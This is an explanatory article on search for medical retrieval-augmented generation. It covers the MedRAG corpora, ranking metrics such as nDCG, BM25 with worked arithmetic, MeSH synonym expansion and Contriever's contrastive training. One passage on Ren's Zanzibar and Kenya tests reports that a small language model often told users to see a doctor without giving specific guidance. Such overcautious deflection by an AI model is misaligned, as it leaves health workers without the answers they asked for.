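# Biomedical, general-purpose and keyword retrieval for supplying medical evidence to language models

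## How medical evidence reaches a language model, and how search quality is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages in a collection of documents, and a language model answers a question with those passages in its prompt. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two weaknesses of language models that RAG addresses in medicine. The models produce fluent but false statements, and their knowledge stops when their training ends, while new trials and guidelines keep appearing. Readers can also check the answer against the retrieved passages.

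The retriever is the search component, and the corpus is the collection it searches. The three kinds of retriever for medical questions are keyword rankers, neural networks trained on general text, and neural networks trained on biomedical text or search records.

### One question through the pipeline

PubMedQA is a set of research questions that Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) drew from PubMed, the main search engine for biomedical articles. One is "Do preoperative statins reduce atrial fibrillation after coronary artery bypass grafting?" Statins lower cholesterol, and atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can follow heart surgery. The question is the title of a 2011 article on 221 patients who had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation occurred afterwards in 16% of the statin group and 33% of the others, and the abstract concludes that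 statins seem to reduce it. The annotators, both medical-degree candidates, labelled the answer "yes". That label reflects one modest study's conclusion, and a wider reading of the literature might not support it.

A RAG system has to find that abstract itself. The best-known open implementation for medicine is MedRAG, a toolkit that Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) released with *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. They first split each corpus into short passages because a whole textbook is many times too long for a prompt.

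| Corpus | Contents | Documents | Passages | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Titles and abstracts of biomedical articles | 23.9 million | 23.9 million | 296 |
| StatPearls | Reference articles for clinicians | 9,330 | 301,200 | 119 |
| Textbooks | Books that US medical students use for licensing exams | 18 | 125,847 | 182 |
| Wikipedia | General encyclopedia | 6.5 million | 29.9 million | 162 |

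A token is a word or part of a word. The four corpora together form MedCorp. Xiong and colleagues give its size as 54.2 million passages in one place and 65.3 million in another; the corpora add up to 54.2 million.

The MedRAG toolkit splits each source into passages differently. Each PubMed passage is one article's title and abstract. PubMed lists more than 36 million articles, and MedRAG keeps those with a valid title and abstract. It leaves out the full text, so no retriever can find a dose or a subgroup result that appears only in the body of a paper. MedRAG splits StatPearls articles into paragraphs, using the headings above each paragraph as its title, and splits textbooks into passages of at most 1,000 characters. Other systems use a far smaller and more selective corpus. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline phone assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that searches 87 guideline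 documents, split into 63,650 passages.

Next, the system builds an index before anyone asks a question. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. A neural index holds a vector for each passage, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Because these vectors already exist, the system only has to encode the question when it arrives.

The retriever then scores the passages against the question and returns the k best, 32 by default in MedRAG and three in Ren's phone assistant. For multiple-choice questions, Xiong and colleagues search with the question alone, because clinicians' real questions don't come with answer options. Some systems then add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question and each passage together and reorders the top results.

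Finally, the language model receives a prompt containing the passages, the question, any answer options and an instruction to reason step by step before choosing. Thirty-two abstracts of average length come to about 9,500 tokens. Of the models in the original tests, GPT-3.5 could fit that many in its 16,384-token context window, but Llama 2, with a 4,096-token window, could not.

Xiong and colleagues report that the source abstract of a PubMedQA question ranked first 79.6% of the time. The rate is probably high partly because the questions are article titles or close variants of them. MedRAG searches titles along with abstracts, so the statin question appears almost word for word in the passage that answers it. A doctor who phrases the same question in private shorthand gives the retriever much less text to match.

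### Three families of retriever

A lexical retriever scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. BM25, the standard lexical retriever, gives rare words more weight than common ones, gives diminishing credit for repetition and corrects for passage length. It needs no training and handles drug names and other exact terms well. He and colleagues found BM25 in more than half of the word-matching biomedical systems they surveyed. However, it doesn't match synonyms such as "cancer" and "neoplasm". The conclusion of the statin abstract uses "AF" and "CABG" where the question spells out both terms, so a passage that used only the abbreviations would match on little more than "preoperative" and "statin".

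A general-purpose dense retriever is a neural network that turns questions and passages into vectors and ranks the passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. It is trained on pairs of texts that belong together (contrastive training), and with enough suitable examples it places "AF" close to "atrial fibrillation" even though the strings differ. How well it handles medical abbreviations depends on how much medical text it was trained on. Contriever, with 110 million parameters, was trained on Wikipedia and web pages. Newer models include Qwen3-Embedding and the BGE family. The BGE models in *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test of retrieval for unusual clinical cases, have from 33 million to 560 million parameters.

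A biomedical retriever works the same way but learns from different data. The best-known is MedCPT, which has 109 million parameters and was trained on 255 million clicks from PubMed's search logs, with each query and the article opened from it serving as an example of a match. BMRetriever and MedEmbed are later biomedical retrievers. MedCPT and Contriever are almost the same size, so differences in their results mostly reflect their training, while differences between MedCPT and a newer general model several times larger reflect both training and size.

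The case for biomedical training therefore depends on two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that retrievers trained on biomedical text find better passages than general-purpose retrievers or keyword search, and the second is that those better passages make the model's answers more reliable.

### Scoring a ranking

Most search scores are calculated from relevance labels, which are people's or language models' judgements of which passages answer a question. Labelling is simple for a PubMedQA question because the question comes from a single abstract. Suppose a retriever returns ten passages for the statin question and ranks that abstract third.

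- Precision@k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. Here precision@10 is 1/10, and precision@3 is 1/3.
- Recall@k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k. The only relevant passage is there, so recall@10 is 1. Recall@2 is 0.
- Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, here 1/3. Averaged over many questions it becomes the mean reciprocal rank (MRR).
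- nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, is 0.5 here.

The last of these takes some arithmetic. Each passage has a relevance grade, and the score divides the grade of the passage at position i by log2(i + 1), so that a passage counts for less the lower it stands. The sum over the first ten positions is the DCG:

DCG@10 = Σ grade(i) / log2(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

nDCG is DCG divided by the DCG of the best possible order, and it runs from 0 to 1. The statin abstract at position 3 contributes 1/log2(4) = 0.5. In the best order it would be first and contribute 1/log2(2) = 1, so nDCG@10 is 0.5. The score would be 0.63 at position 2, 0.29 at position 10, and 0 at position 11. Recall@10 is 1 at every position from 1 to 10.

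Relevance grades affect nDCG when passages differ in usefulness. If a retriever ranks a grade-1 passage first and a grade-2 passage third, and no other passages are relevant, the DCG is 1 + 2/2 = 2. The ideal order would score 2 + 1/log2(3) = 2.63, so nDCG@10 is 2/2.63 = 0.76.

*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark that compared ten retrieval systems on 18 datasets, used nDCG@10 as its single score, and others followed. Unlike nDCG, precision and recall ignore the order within the top k, and MRR cannot use graded labels. Recall@10 is also necessarily low when a query has many relevant documents. TREC-COVID, one of BEIR's biomedical datasets, averages 493.5 relevant documents per query, so ten results can hold at most about 2% of them. nDCG@10 avoids this problem because it compares the results with an ideal ranking that also has only ten places.

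Gaps in the relevance labels affect all of these scores, because nobody reads millions of abstracts for each question. Annotators usually judge passages that existing search systems, often keyword systems, have retrieved, and the scoring treats unjudged passages as irrelevant. A neural retriever therefore gets no credit for finding a good passage that those systems missed. When Thakur and colleagues filled in the missing judgements for TREC-COVID, the scores of systems that do not rely on word matching improved significantly.

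### Relevance scores and answer scores

Researchers can compare retrievers without labelled passages by keeping the language model and prompt fixed, changing only the retriever, and counting correct answers. This is often the only option when a dataset has no labels. MIRAGE, the set of 7,663 medical questions on which Xiong and colleagues tested MedRAG, combines five datasets. PubMedQA and BioASQ come with labelled passages, but the three exam datasets do not. Answer scores measure what users care about, but they also depend on what the model already knew and how well it uses the retrieved passages.

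The two measures can change by very different amounts. In *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026), reordering search results with MedCPT's reranker raised the share of questions with the right passage in the top ten from 46.6% to 60.6%, but correct answers rose only from 44.8% to 48.6%. Out of every thousand questions, 123 answers turned from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong. In Ren's test on clinical vignettes from Kenya, a better embedding model (the network that produces the vectors) raised the precision of the top three passages from 0.270 to 0.396, but the share of expert-listed key facts in the answers barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.126. The four-billion-parameter language model that wrote the answers scored 0.178 on key facts when given no passages.

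Part of the explanation is that precision and nDCG treat all irrelevant passages as equally worthless. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, or distractors, and varied how strongly the distractors prompted a model to answer. Llama 70B answered 90.3% of general-knowledge questions correctly with weak distractors and 83.5% with strong ones. Qwen 7B's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 78.7%. The usual search scores would be the same in both conditions. The paper also cites evidence that irrelevant passages from a strong retriever mislead models more than those from a weak one, presumably because they are closer to the topic. A better retriever's errors could therefore offset some of the benefit of the additional relevant passages it finds.

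The number of passages matters for a similar reason. Recall@k never falls as k grows, but on PubMedQA, Xiong and colleagues found high accuracy with a single passage and lower accuracy as they added more. Position also matters. When Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage down a list of irrelevant ones, nDCG fell steadily, while the model's accuracy fell and then recovered towards the end. The effect of position may be small in ordinary use, since their replacement for nDCG, which subtracts points for distracting passages, predicted accuracy about as well when it ignored position.

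Retrieved evidence can also be lost before the model reads it. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined general-knowledge questions under a limit on prompt length. For 27% of the questions where the search had worked perfectly, the system cut the answer text when it trimmed the passages to fit. Whether that text reached the prompt predicted the quality of the model's answer better than recall did.

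Ren's null result has a different cause. The corpus held relevant material for 96.5% of the Kenyan questions, and the better embedding model brought more of it into the prompt. Ren mainly blames the small language model, which often told users to see a doctor without giving specific guidance. A new prompt cut these deflections from about 33% to 3% of answers, but the model still did best without passages. Ren also notes that a passage can be on topic, and so count as relevant, without containing the facts on the expert's list.

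Relevance scores still have some use. Trappolini and colleagues measured how well nDCG predicted which sets of passages would lead to correct answers. On the biomedical questions of BioASQ, the rank correlation was between 0.62 and 0.75 across six models. The study's design favours a high correlation, though, because half of the passage sets contained no relevant passage, and an answer could count as correct only if a relevant passage was present. nDCG is probably worse at predicting which of two competent retrievers will lead to more correct answers, since both usually find something relevant.

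How much a better retriever could help depends on what causes a system's errors. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) sorts one system's errors on US licensing-exam questions by primary cause. In 35.9% of the errors, no relevant page appeared among the top 100 results, and in another 19.7%, a filter discarded a relevant page that the first search had found. The model misread a relevant page in 29.5%, and in the other 14.9%, the system had rewritten the query and drifted off topic. One person assigned the causes, so the shares are rough. By these figures, perfect search and filtering could have fixed at most 56% of the errors, and fewer if the model had misread some of the recovered pages.

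## Word matching with BM25

Stephen Robertson and colleagues at City University in London developed BM25 in the 1990s while building a search system named Okapi. "BM" stands for "best matching", and 25 is the formula's number in a series. Lucene, the open-source library that much of the world's search software is built on, uses BM25 by default.

BM25 treats a passage as a bag of words. It counts how often each word of the question occurs in the passage and ignores their order, so "the rash preceded the drug" and "the drug preceded the rash" get the same score.

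### The formula

A passage's score is a sum over the words, or terms, of the question:

score = Σ rarity(t) × tf / (tf + k1 × L)

rarity(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

L = 1 − b + b × (passage length / average passage length)

Here tf is the number of times the term t occurs in the passage, N is the number of passages in the corpus, and n is the number that contain t. Whoever runs the search chooses k1 and b.

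The rarity weight, or inverse document frequency, comes from a probability argument. Let p be the chance that a relevant passage contains the term, and q the chance that an irrelevant one does. The term's value as evidence of relevance is ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]. Nobody knows before the search which passages are relevant, so BM25 sets p to 0.5 for every term, and p cancels out. It estimates q as n/N, because almost every passage in a large corpus is irrelevant to any one question. That leaves ln((N − n)/n). The added 0.5s keep the result finite. Lucene's version of the formula also adds the 1, which prevents negative weights for words that occur in more than half the passages.

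The fraction tf / (tf + k1 × L) rises with each repetition of a term but never reaches 1, an effect known as saturation. A smaller k1 makes the curve level off sooner. Repetition matters only as a sign that the passage is about the term's subject. A second mention of a drug makes that noticeably more likely, while a tenth adds almost nothing. Robertson's group first modelled this idea statistically, but the model contained quantities they could not easily estimate, so they replaced it with a simple curve of similar shape.

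L corrects word counts for passage length. If a passage is long because its author is wordy, its counts should shrink in proportion, but if it is long because it covers more material, they should not. A corpus contains both kinds of passage, so b sets how much of the correction to apply, from none at 0 to all of it at 1.

In *Which BM25 Do You Mean?*, Kamphuis, de Vries and colleagues (2020) compared eight versions of BM25 that differ in their details. They tested them on three collections of news articles and found no significant difference in search quality. They note that mundane choices, such as which common words to leave out of the index, often matter more. They did not test medical text, but nothing about the versions suggests that the result would differ for it.

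### A worked example

Xiong and colleagues ran BM25 with the default settings of Pyserini, a research toolkit. Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT*, give those defaults as k1 = 0.9 and b = 0.4. Somewhat higher values have worked better in experiments on other collections, with k1 from 1.2 to 2 and b from 0.5 to 0.8.

MedRAG includes 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, which *MRAG* (2026), a later biomedical benchmark, also searches. If a drug name occurred in 23,900 of them, or one in a thousand, its rarity weight would be ln(1,000) = 6.91. If a general word such as "reduce" occurred in 2.39 million, or one in ten, its weight would be ln(10) = 2.30. Each tenfold drop in the number of abstracts containing a word adds 2.3 to its weight. The original formula, without the added 1, gives 6.91 for the drug name and 2.20 for the general word.

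For a passage of average length, L is 1. If a term occurs twice, the saturation fraction is 2 / (2 + 0.9) = 0.6897. The drug name then contributes 6.908 × 0.6897 = 4.76 to the score, and the general word contributes 2.303 × 0.6897 = 1.59.

| Occurrences in the passage | Saturation fraction | Drug name (1 abstract in 1,000) | General word (1 abstract in 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.526 | 3.64 | 1.21 |
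| 2 | 0.690 | 4.76 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 0.847 | 5.85 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 6.34 | 2.11 |
| Upper limit | 1 | 6.91 | 2.30 |

A single mention of the drug name adds more to a passage's score than any number of repetitions of the general word. A passage without the drug name has to match more than three such general words, equally often, to score higher than one that has it. A gene symbol found in only 239 abstracts has a weight of 11.5, as much as five general words combined.

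Saturation is a large part of why BM25 ranks the passage with the drug name higher. TF-IDF, an older scheme, in its simplest form multiplies the rarity weight by the raw count, so ten occurrences of the general word would score 23.0 and three occurrences of the drug name would score 20.7. Under BM25 the same passages score 2.1 and 5.3.

Length matters less at these settings. Two mentions of the drug add 5.08 to the score of an abstract half the average length and 4.24 to that of one twice the average. The length correction can still favor shorter documents in a mixed corpus. If one index held all four MedRAG sources, a StatPearls paragraph of typical length that named a drug once would score about 17% more for that name than a typical PubMed abstract that also named it once, because the paragraph is shorter.

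Some systems also give extra weight to words in titles. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) used the same k1 and b but indexed each title's words twice. A drug named only once, in the title, then counts as two mentions and scores 4.76 instead of 3.64, ignoring the small effect of the added length.

Rare terms lose some of their advantage when a long question repeats general words, because standard implementations add a term's score once for each time it occurs in the question. If a patient history uses a general word five times, a passage that contains the word twice scores 5 × 1.59 ≈ 7.94 for it, more than the 4.76 for two mentions of a drug that the history names once. The licensing-exam questions in MIRAGE average 177 tokens, compared with 24 for PubMedQA, so this problem is more likely to affect them.

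Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested a variant of BM25 that squares the rarity weight and gives repeated words in the question diminishing weight, as BM25 already does for documents. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of long questions that require reasoning, it raised average nDCG@10 from 0.137 to 0.148. The score rose from 0.182 to 0.197 on biology questions but fell from 0.134 to 0.127 on psychology questions. The gains mostly disappeared on five other groups of benchmarks, so the variant is worth testing on long clinical questions but is not a safe default.

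### What exact matching gives a medical search

Medical terms with similar spellings can mean different things. *An improved BM25 algorithm for clinical decision support in Precision Medicine* includes two patient cases from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. Both patients have melanoma with a mutation in the BRAF gene, but one has the V600E variant and the other has E586K. BM25 treats these variant names as unrelated strings, and each is rare enough that abstracts containing it rank at the top.

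A dense retriever can confuse similar names. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023), who introduced the biomedical retriever MedCPT, give the example of a search for the gene MAP3K3, for which MedCPT also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7, a different gene. This probably happens because the names differ by one character and the genes belong to the same family, so articles about them end up with similar vectors. With BM25, an article that never mentions MAP3K3 scores nothing for that term. Jin and colleagues don't measure how often MedCPT makes this mistake.

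BM25's scores are also easy to inspect. A developer can list what each word contributed to a passage's score, such as 4.76 from the drug name and 1.59 from "reduce", and find the word that put a bad result at the top. MedCPT's score comes from multiplying two lists of 768 numbers, none of which corresponds to a particular word. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that models like theirs are less controllable and explainable than BM25, and they suggest combining the two approaches.

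Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attribute BM25's strength on drug names, gene identifiers and anatomical terms to its independence from training data. A newly approved drug is searchable as soon as the first abstract about it enters the index, and BM25 gives its name a very high weight because few abstracts mention it. A neural model trained before the drug existed was trained on no examples of the name. This helps to explain why BM25 remains competitive with many neural retrievers on biomedical benchmarks.

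How exactly BM25 matches terms depends on how the index splits text into words. An index that splits at hyphens stores "IL-6", an immune signalling protein, as "il" and "6", and the "6" matches any abstract containing that number. Indexes usually also reduce words to their stems, so "statins" matches "statin".

### When the words differ

BM25 does not match synonyms, a problem known as vocabulary mismatch that affects many everyday medical terms. A patient may ask about a "heart attack" when the abstract uses "myocardial infarction", and a nurse may type the brand name "Lipitor" when the trial report uses "atorvastatin". American authors write "acetaminophen" where British ones write "paracetamol". Even an exact gene symbol can fail to match, because some papers call MAP3K3 by its other name, MEKK3. In each case BM25 gives the passage no credit for the term, which lowers the passage's score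 substantially because the term is usually the rarest in the question.

The reverse problem occurs when one word has several meanings. Bal and Puhan note that "MI" can stand for myocardial infarction or mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. Jin and colleagues searched for "lead heart damage" on PubMed, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, and all three returned articles in which something "leads to" heart damage. Their model, MedCPT, returned articles on lead poisoning and on leads, the wires of implanted heart devices. Jin and colleagues chose the query themselves, and the three services use more than plain BM25, but the error is typical of word matching.

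The National Library of Medicine, which runs PubMed, partly remedies mismatch by tagging articles with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a list of standard headings with their synonyms. Each article gets the headings that apply to it, whatever words it uses. The tags can also be used to estimate how common mismatch is. In *Identification of the Best Semantic Expansion to Query PubMed* (2020), Massonnaud, Kerdelhué and colleagues tested 26,636 headings by searching titles and abstracts for each heading's own words and counting the articles tagged with it as relevant. On average, the search found 31% of the tagged articles.

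That figure probably overstates the problem for BM25. PubMed's heading search includes narrower headings, so articles on renal hypertension count as relevant to "hypertension". Massonnaud and colleagues also required matches to set phrases, whereas BM25 also scores matches on single words. A passage that lacks a query term loses that term's whole contribution to its score, but mismatch has little effect on the term weights. If p were 0.31 instead of the 0.5 assumed in BM25, every rarity weight would fall by 0.8, which is much less than the 4.6 difference between the weights of the drug name and the general word.

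### Adding synonyms from MeSH

PubMed uses MeSH to rewrite queries. As *A tutorial on information retrieval* explains, a search for "high blood pressure" also looks for articles tagged "hypertension" or a narrower heading such as "Hypertension, Renal". This works well for tagged articles, because the tag can match even when the article's wording differs from the query's. MedRAG's PubMed passages, however, don't include the tags. A system that searches them can add MeSH synonyms to the question, but a synonym helps only if it appears in the abstract's text.

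Adding synonyms to a query gives a limited gain. In the study by Massonnaud and colleagues, searching for a heading's MeSH synonyms found 38% of the tagged articles, up from 31%, and precision, the share of results that were relevant, rose from 44% to 51%. Synonyms from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a larger resource that links many medical vocabularies, found more articles (41% in the paper's abstract, 46% in its results table). The effect varied widely by heading. MeSH synonyms gave clearly better precision than PubMed's own query rewriting for 9,650 headings and clearly worse precision for 3,299.

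A single overly broad synonym can fill search results with irrelevant articles. UMLS lists "interactions" as a synonym for the heading "drug interactions", and only 5.1% of the articles found with the UMLS list were relevant, compared with 56.3% for a list compiled by the researchers' own group. BM25 would reduce this error because "interactions" is a common word and gets a low weight. But BM25 scores each word of a multi-word synonym separately, so adding "heart attack" to a question about myocardial infarction also raises the scores of abstracts about panic attacks.

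Synonyms help most with articles that have no tags yet. In *Performance evaluation of unified medical language system®'s synonyms expansion to query PubMed*, Griffon, Chebil and colleagues (2012) found that UMLS synonyms retrieved new articles for 45.5% of queries and increased the number of untagged articles found by 23.7% on average. Of those, 82% were less than four months old. Four experts judged about half of the results relevant. The researchers chose queries to bring out the difference between the two methods, so ordinary queries would probably gain less.

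Adding MeSH terms to queries has had mixed results in ranked search, which is closer to how RAG systems work. *Boolean versus ranked querying for biomedical systematic reviews* describes three ways of adding them, none of which improved the results. In *Study of Query Expansion Techniques and Their Application*, adding MeSH headings to queries under a BM25 weighting improved results about as much as pseudo-relevance feedback, which needs no medical vocabulary. Pseudo-relevance feedback runs the search once, adds words from the top results to the query and searches again. It tends to fail on hard queries, where the top results are poor.

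A language model can also supply the alternative wordings. Bal and Puhan had GPT-4o-mini write three new versions of each of 250 biomedical questions and merged the search results. Precision fell from 0.809 to 0.671 and recall from 0.887 to 0.839. They used a dense retriever, so the result doesn't carry over directly to BM25. The drop may also be partly due to their merging rule, which ranked passages by how many versions of the question retrieved them and broke ties by document number, discarding the original order within each list.

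A synonym list can't cover a question that describes something without naming it. A patient who reports crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm may need a passage on myocardial infarction, but "crushing chest pain" is a symptom, not another name for the disease. To connect the two, a retriever has to learn from examples which descriptions go with which passages.

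## How general-purpose dense retrievers such as Contriever learn relevance

A dense retriever can rank an abstract on myocardial infarction highly for a question about a heart attack only if training has given the two phrases similar vectors. The texts it ranks as relevant therefore depend on the pairs of texts in its training data. Contriever, which researchers at Meta released in 2021, learned from fragments of Wikipedia articles and web pages. Later general-purpose retrievers learned from different material, including scientific papers, search queries and questions written by language models.

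### Two encoders

A neural network compares a question with a passage most accurately when it processes both together. This is too slow for a first search, as Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) explain in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, which introduced Contriever. The network would have to process every passage again for each new question, which means 23.9 million runs per question for MedRAG's PubMed abstracts.

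Dense retrievers avoid this by using one encoder for the passages, which it encodes in advance, and another for the question. In Contriever both encoders are the same network, a language model named BERT. Izacard and colleagues found that sharing one network generally made the retriever more robust on unfamiliar kinds of text. The network computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token, taking the surrounding tokens into account, and averages these vectors into one for the whole text.

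The similarity of two vectors is their inner product, calculated by multiplying the numbers at each position and adding up the products. If vectors had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96 with a passage at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 with a passage at (1, 0). Finding the k passages with the highest scores is a nearest-neighbour search. Software such as the FAISS library can compare the question with every stored vector, or save time by checking only the most promising groups of vectors, at the risk of missing a good passage. At four bytes per number, Contriever's vectors for the PubMed abstracts take up about 73 gigabytes.

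To search quickly, a dense retriever computes one vector for each passage in advance and uses it for every question. Izacard and colleagues note that a single vector cannot capture fine-grained interactions between the terms of a question and a passage. This is probably part of why dense retrievers confuse names such as MAP3K3 and MAP3K7.

### The contrastive loss

Training minimizes a loss, a number that falls as the encoder gets better at ranking passages. Each training example has a question q, its matching passage p+, and K negatives p1 to pK, which are passages that count as wrong answers. The score s(q, p) is the similarity between a question and a passage. Training works like a multiple-choice test in which p+ is the right answer.

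Similarity scores are not probabilities, since they can be negative and need not add up to 1. Raising e to the power of each score makes them all positive, and dividing by their total makes them add up to 1. The probability of the right answer is therefore

P = e^(s(q, p+)/τ) / [e^(s(q, p+)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q, pi)/τ)], with the sum over i = 1 to K

The temperature τ is a constant that the developers choose. The loss is the negative logarithm of P:

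loss = −ln P

The loss is 0 when P is 1 and grows without limit as P approaches 0. Researchers call it InfoNCE, and MedCPT's training uses a version of it. Izacard and colleagues omit the logarithm from the formula, probably by mistake.

Suppose the batch for the question about statins before heart surgery contains the matching abstract and two negatives. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

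| Passage | Similarity | Probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins and atrial fibrillation after bypass surgery (match) | 0.80 | 0.408 | 0.881 |
| Statins and stroke prevention | 0.70 | 0.369 | 0.119 |
| Inhalers for childhood asthma | 0.20 | 0.224 | 0.000005 |

Contriever uses a temperature of 0.05, and dividing the three scores by it gives 16, 14 and 4. P is e^16 / (e^16 + e^14 + e^4) = 0.881, and the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. If the stroke abstract scored 0.82 instead of 0.70, it would outrank the match, and the loss would rise to 0.91.

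The probabilities also determine how strongly a training step moves each score. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is −(1 − P)/τ for the match and, for each negative, its own probability divided by τ. At a temperature of 0.05, the slopes are −2.4 for the match and +2.4 for the stroke abstract, so training raises the match's score and lowers the stroke abstract's. The slope for the asthma abstract is about 22,000 times smaller than the stroke abstract's. At a temperature of 1, the slopes of the two negatives would differ only by a factor of 1.6.

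At a low temperature, a retriever learns almost entirely from hard negatives, which are wrong passages that resemble the right one. If all the negatives are plainly off topic, the loss is close to zero and training changes the retriever little.

### Training on cropped text

People ordinarily make training pairs by matching questions with passages by hand. Izacard and colleagues avoided this by taking both parts of each pair from the same text.

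1. Take pieces of 256 tokens from Wikipedia or from CCNet, a filtered collection of web pages. Half the batches come from each source.
2. Cut two spans from each piece at random, independently of each other. Each is between 5% and 50% of the piece's length, or about 13 to 128 tokens. Delete a random 10% of the tokens in each span.
3. Treat one span as the question and the other as its matching passage.
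4. Compute the loss against a queue of 131,072 negatives, which are the vectors of passages from earlier batches. With 2,048 pairs in a batch, the queue holds the last 64 batches.
5. Adjust the question encoder to lower the loss.
6. Update the passage encoder, a separate copy during training, by keeping 99.95% of its weights and mixing in 0.05% of the question encoder's.

Contriever trains on about a billion pairs over 500,000 steps. It keeps a queue of passage vectors from earlier batches to use as negatives, so it can have many negatives without a larger batch and more memory. The queued vectors come from slightly older versions of the network, and they would be poor negatives if the network had changed quickly in the meantime. Updating the passage encoder slowly limits this problem, because its weights are in effect an average over roughly the last 2,000 steps. In tests of queues from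 2,048 to 131,072 negatives, larger queues gave better retrieval on average, though the gains varied by dataset.

### What the crops teach about relevance

Contriever trains on pairs of spans cropped at random from the same document, so it learns to match texts that could come from one document. Such texts mostly share a topic. They also often share words, because two spans of average length from the same piece of text overlap about 61% of the time. Contriever therefore learns something like BM25's exact matching along with looser similarity.

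Izacard and colleagues compared cropping with an older method, the inverse Cloze task, which removes a span from a text and pairs it with the rest. When trained on Wikipedia alone, the cropping model averaged an nDCG@10 of 0.322 and the inverse Cloze model 0.259. The gap was by far the largest on Quora, a set of duplicate questions, where the scores were 0.754 and 0.276, because training on overlapping crops prepares a retriever to match near-copies.

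Cropping can also teach some medical synonyms. An encyclopedia article on heart attacks uses "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" throughout, so spans from it will often pair one term with the other. Cropping can teach only synonyms that occur together in Wikipedia or on the web, where terms from specialist papers will often be missing or rare.

Contriever is trained on pairs of spans cropped from the same document. This does much less to teach it which passages answer a medical question than which are on the same subject. The spans are fragments of running text, so the network gets few examples of questions paired with answers. Two abstracts that reach opposite conclusions about preoperative statins share a topic and most of their vocabulary, and cropping doesn't train the network to tell them apart. It also doesn't teach the network that a randomised trial is better evidence than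 a case report. A patient's history and the guideline that applies to it seldom appear in one document, so this training probably helps little with long clinical questions.

The negatives have a similar weakness. If one web text in 10,000 discussed statins, a queue of 131,072 negatives would hold about 13 such texts. Nearly all the rest would be as easy to reject as the asthma abstract, so the network would learn little about distinguishing one statin trial from another. When the queue does contain a second good passage on the same question, the loss treats it as a wrong match.

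*Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) describes pairs of spans from the same document as pseudo-positive, because the two spans may have little to do with each other. It gives more weight during training to the pairs that seem more relevant.

On BEIR, the general benchmark on which Thakur and colleagues compared retrievers, Contriever often found the relevant passages but did not rank them near the top. Its recall@100 was higher than BM25's on 11 of 15 datasets, but its average nDCG@10 was lower, at 0.360 against 0.417.

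### The version fine-tuned on web searches

Izacard and colleagues also released a version that they trained further on MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine with passages that people had marked as answering them. They dropped the queue and used the other passages in each batch of 1,024 as negatives. After 20,000 steps, they used that model to find hard negatives, then trained a second model, using a hard negative as the extra negative for each question 10% of the time.

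Fine-tuning on MS MARCO raised the average nDCG@10 of the cropped-text version of Contriever from 0.371 to 0.466 on the other 14 BEIR datasets, where BM25 scored 0.430. Contriever therefore beats keyword search on average only after fine-tuning, so benchmark results for "Contriever" need to state which version was used.

On the biomedical dataset TREC-COVID, the cropped-text version scored 0.274 against BM25's 0.656. Izacard and colleagues suggest that its training text was a poor fit because it predates the pandemic. The version fine-tuned on MS MARCO's web searches scored 0.596, although MS MARCO also predates the pandemic. Missing vocabulary can therefore explain only part of the original deficit, and much of it probably came from the lack of training on real questions. Gaps in TREC-COVID's relevance labels may account for some of the rest.

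A small number of training examples from the target field can also help, but the gain varies by dataset. With 729 training queries from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against abstracts, the cropped-text version's score rose from 0.649 to 0.840. With 2,590 queries from NFCorpus, a medical dataset, it rose only from 0.317 to 0.336.

### General-purpose retrievers since Contriever

Microsoft trained its E5 models on text pairs that already existed on the web instead of random crops. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, collected 1.3 billion pairs, such as posts with comments, questions with upvoted answers, and titles with the text below them. They trained a first model on all the pairs, used it to rank each pair's passage against a million random ones, and kept the pair only if its passage came in the top two. This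 left about 270 million pairs.

Some general-purpose retrievers are trained partly on scientific papers. About 90 million of E5's training pairs came from S2ORC, a corpus of papers from many fields, including medicine. These pairs match titles with abstracts, and papers with the papers they cite. A title and its abstract resemble a PubMedQA question and its source, so E5 was trained on a very similar task. Wang and colleagues gave these pairs a weight of 0.3 to avoid overfitting to science, and they do not report how many were medical. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists the same kinds of S2ORC pairs, and *M3-Embedding* (2024), which introduced the multilingual retriever BGE-M3, also lists S2ORC as a source.

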